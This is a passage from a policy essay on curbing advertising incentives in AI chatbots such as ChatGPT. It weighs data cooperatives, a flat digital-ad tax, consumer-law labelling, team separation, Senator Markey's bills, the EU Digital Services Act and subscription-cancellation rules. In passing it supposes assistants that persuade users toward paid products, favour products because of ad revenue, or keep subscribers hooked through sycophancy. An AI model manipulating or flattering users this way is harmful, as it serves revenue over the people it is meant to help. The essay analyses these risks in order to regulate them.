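This would directly reduce what a company gains from learning more about its users. It could also help subscribers, because if a cooperative held their chat history, they could take it to a rival company without having to explain their debts and family circumstances again. None of Hitzig's other proposals would make it easier to leave a company.

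An assistant is a harder case because it needs the data constantly. A MIDATA member might consider a few requests a year, but ChatGPT may draw on past chats in every reply. Most people would probably give blanket permission and forget about it. The trust would therefore have to let the company use the data for answers but not for ads, and check that it complied. Even then, an ad system that could read only the current message could use what the user wrote there, such as the fact that their mattress is fifteen years old.

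### Taxing ads

In 2024, Acemoglu and Johnson proposed making ads less profitable through a flat 50% tax on a company's annual digital ad revenue above $500 million, starting with revenue earned in the US. They would tax revenue rather than profits because multinational companies can easily move profits to countries with low taxes. They want the tax to push companies towards subscriptions, not to raise money, because they think subscription revenue depends on lasting quality.

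Under Acemoglu and Johnson's proposal, OpenAI's current ad revenue of $3 billion a year would be taxed $1.25 billion if it all came from the US, and less in practice. If that revenue reached the $100 billion OpenAI projects by 2030, the maximum tax would be nearly $50 billion a year. The economist Paul Romer's earlier proposal exempts the first $5 billion and taxes larger companies at higher rates, so OpenAI would currently owe nothing. Acemoglu and Johnson set their threshold lower because they think smaller platforms can do the same damage.

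In the mattress example, such a tax would cut the ad's immediate value from 7.2 cents to 3.6. If the later 5.7 cents came from the chance of a subscription, which isn't taxed, the company would now leave the ad out. But if the 5.7 cents came entirely from ads it could show the user later, the tax would halve that too, to 2.85 cents, and the company would still show the ad. The tax therefore reduces ads more for people who might subscribe than for people who never would.

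These people could also lose the most from the tax. Ji and colleagues find that ads can pay for a useful service for people who would otherwise get none, and a company that earned half as much from the ads would have less reason to provide it. The government could spend the tax revenue on access for these users, but Acemoglu and Johnson don't propose that.

The case for taxing ads also rests on social media, where companies earn more from ads by holding people's attention with outrage and envy. That argument applies less well to an AI company paid by the click, which earns more when users shop than when they have long conversations. A company might also replace taxed ads with sales commissions, which it earns on any purchase, whether or not it benefits the user. Subscription revenue doesn't depend only on quality either, because it can come from people who have forgotten they subscribe or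 can't manage without the service.

### Rules on chatbot ads

Consumer law in the US and the EU already prohibits hiding that a recommendation is paid for, which makes secret sponsorship risky. But a label satisfies much of the law, and in the book experiment labels did little to reduce a persuasive assistant's influence. The rules also don't cover a model that favours products in general because ad revenue influenced the choice of model.

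The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants regulators to go further by banning paid influence over chatbots' answers, requiring regular independent audits of AI ad systems, and making companies strictly separate the teams that optimise ads from those that align the model. Separating the teams would make it harder for ad revenue to influence which version of a model the company releases. But the company would still want ad revenue, and executives in charge of both teams would still see the figures. Regulators would need access to internal records to check that the teams were really separate.

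US Senator Edward Markey has questioned AI companies about ads in chatbots. Such inquiries can embarrass a company and put its promises on record, which makes it more awkward to break them later. But a senator acting alone can't force a company to answer, and an inquiry doesn't change what the company earns.

Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would go further by banning chatbot ads aimed at minors. OpenAI launched its ads only for adults, so the ban would mainly stop it from targeting minors later and apply the same limit to its rivals. The ban wouldn't cover ads for adults, and a companion app could still charge a lonely teenager for a subscription. To comply, companies would also have to work out which users are minors, which could mean collecting more information about everyone.

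The EU has gone furthest in regulating ChatGPT. On 31 August it placed the assistant under the strictest tier of its Digital Services Act, which covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Mint, ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot in that tier. OpenAI has four months, until around the end of this year, to comply with the extra duties.

OpenAI will have to identify and reduce risks to minors, to fundamental rights and to users' physical and mental well-being. The Act also requires yearly independent audits, a public archive of ads and data access for approved researchers. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue. The Act is the only measure discussed here that makes harming users' well-being costly however the company charges. A sycophantic model that kept subscribers coming back could be as much of a problem under the Act as one that sold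 more ads.

The Act has gaps, however. It bans online platforms from using profiles to target ads at minors, or to target anyone by sensitive data such as health. These bans may not cover ChatGPT, because the European Commission classified it as a search engine, although EU privacy law separately restricts the use of health data. OpenAI also writes its own risk assessment and pays its auditors. The auditors are more likely to look for severe harms, such as delusions, than for small, widespread ones, such as an assistant leaving millions of people slightly worse at managing their money.

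### Rules on cancelling

In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have made leaving a subscription as easy as joining. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions took effect, because the agency had skipped a required step. The FTC has since begun work on a replacement. A weaker 2010 law still requires online sellers to get customers' informed consent to recurring charges and give them a simple way to stop, and the FTC relied on it in its case against Amazon over Prime.

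In the EU, people who sign up for a service online generally have 14 days to withdraw, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide a clearly labelled way to do so online. The right to withdraw helps someone who quickly regrets subscribing, but not someone who stops using an assistant in the third month.

Easier cancellation stops companies from profiting by obstructing people who have decided to leave, but it doesn't help those who have forgotten that they are paying. Making subscribers actively renew every six months, the remedy that Einav and colleagues modelled, would help both groups. However, some people would lose a service they wanted because they missed an email. A company could avoid most of this by pausing the subscription of anyone who hadn't used it for two months and restarting it, with their stored chats intact, when they came back.
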